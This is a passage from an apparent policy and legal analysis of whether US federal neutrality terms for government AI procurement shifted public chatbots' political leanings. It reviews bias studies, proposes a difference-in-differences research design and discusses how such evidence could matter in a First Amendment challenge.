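After the order, the Brookings researchers tested seven chatbots for a political shift. They gave them the Political Compass Test and a Pew quiz, then compared the answers with results that the researcher David Rozado had published in 2024. They found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots had become meaningfully more conservative. Grok was the exception, moving to the right on the Political Compass Test, although the Pew quiz still placed it on the left.

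Elon Musk, who owns xAI, is a more obvious cause of Grok's shift than procurement. In July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. The New York Times found that Grok's answers to more than half of the paper's questions had moved right between the May and July versions. Musk had announced the change publicly, so the timing alone does not show that the order caused it.

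Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differed from its predecessor, refusing many more of the quiz questions. Anthropic released it two months after the order, and Brookings inferred that the company may have added safeguards. The change could be spillover from the federal terms, since declining to state opinions fits the neutrality principle. It could equally be a continuation of training that began in 2024.

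Later tests found no general move to the right. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played political scenarios. Seven scored as liberal, while Grok's average was slightly conservative but not distinguishable from zero. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test conducted in June. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's DeepSeek showed the strongest left lean, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of cases. OpenAI and Google both sell to the US government, yet their models scored at opposite ends of the test. If federal terms were strongly shaping public models, their results should have been more similar.

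The best evidence of a recent change comes from *Changing Tunes*, which put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a developer released a new version. They also became more hedged. All three developers sell to the government or have tried to, so the study has no comparison group and can't separate the effect of federal terms from an industry-wide trend.

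An older result shows why that comparison matters. *“Turning right”?* reports more than 3,000 political tests on successive versions of ChatGPT, which also shifted to the right, though they remained libertarian-left. The versions that moved, listed in ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, date from November 2023. If Trump had signed his order that autumn, the shift would have looked like strong evidence of spillover.

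A search for rightward movement could also miss the rules' most likely effect. A developer trying to satisfy a neutrality term might produce a model that hedges more, refuses more or presents two sides where it used to give a verdict. *Changing Tunes* found extra hedging, which fits that description, but a developer's ordinary caution before an election could also have caused it.

### A study that could separate cause from timing

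A convincing study would ask three groups of models the same questions every week: government versions, public versions from the same developers, and public models from developers that don't sell to the US government. It would score refusals and hedging as well as political direction. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for this kind of continuous testing because models change without notice and researchers can't ask an old version new questions.

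The main calculation, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in government suppliers' public models with the change in other developers' models over the same period. Suppose the suppliers' models argue only the left's side on 60 percent of questions before the order and 50 percent after it, while the figure for other developers' models falls from 58 to 55 percent. The first group fell by 10 points and the second by 3, so the order's estimated effect is a 7-point reduction. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the order.

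| Government version | Supplier's public version | Other developers' models | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | No change | No change | Federal terms work and stay within government |
| Changes | Changes the same way | No change | Spillover |
| Changes | Changes the same way | Change the same way | An industry trend, or developers copying each other |
| No change | Changes | No change | Pressure on public products, such as Bailey's letters |

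The comparison group is the weakest part of the design. Many developers outside the federal market are Chinese or European and face different political pressures. Some also train on text written by American models, so a change in ChatGPT could later appear in their models and hide real spillover. There are also few developers to compare. With four suppliers and three others, there are only 35 ways to divide the companies into groups of those sizes. Even if every supplier's model moved further than every other developer's, this would happen by chance once in 35 times. Asking another 10,000 questions wouldn't help, because the comparison needs more companies.

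Researchers also need model answers recorded before July 2025. The dataset behind *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) contains 12 models' responses to more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. It is a useful baseline, though most of it is about one election. For later comparisons, *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, by Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, recommends testing dated model versions so that researchers know which version gave each answer. A study of spillover should also test the public apps, because a developer can change an app's system prompt without changing the dated model.

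Access to government versions would require an agency's help. GSA already has the right to run automated tests on the models its contractors supply. It could put the same questions to the public versions and publish both sets of answers at little extra cost.

Even a clean result wouldn't establish the developer's motive. Metaxa and Engler found in their monitoring project that GPT-5 refused more abortion questions in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and that its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. They say such data can't prove a causal link. Dated changes to grading instructions, or internal messages that mention federal terms, would be much stronger evidence, and a court could order a company to produce them.

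### Why the answer matters in court

If a developer challenged a neutrality term under *Alliance for Open Society*, evidence that the term had also changed the models the developer sells to the public would help its case by suggesting that the term had reached speech outside the contract.

Proof that public models changed would not settle such a case, because government lawyers would answer that the developer could have built a separate version and made a business decision to save money by using one model. The developer would need to show that a separate version was impractical, or that officials had insisted on changes to the shared model. Its cost estimates and correspondence with the agency would probably matter more than any bias score. A developer that changed its model in anticipation of federal terms, before bidding on any contract, would have the weakest claim, because no official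 had yet imposed a condition on it.

A developer could also win without evidence of spillover if the contract explicitly regulated its other products. None of the current texts does that, though the order's phrase about how a model is "developed" comes closest. In its formal rule, GSA could remove most of the doubt by extending the March draft's sentence about retraining to every duty that concerns a model's answers.
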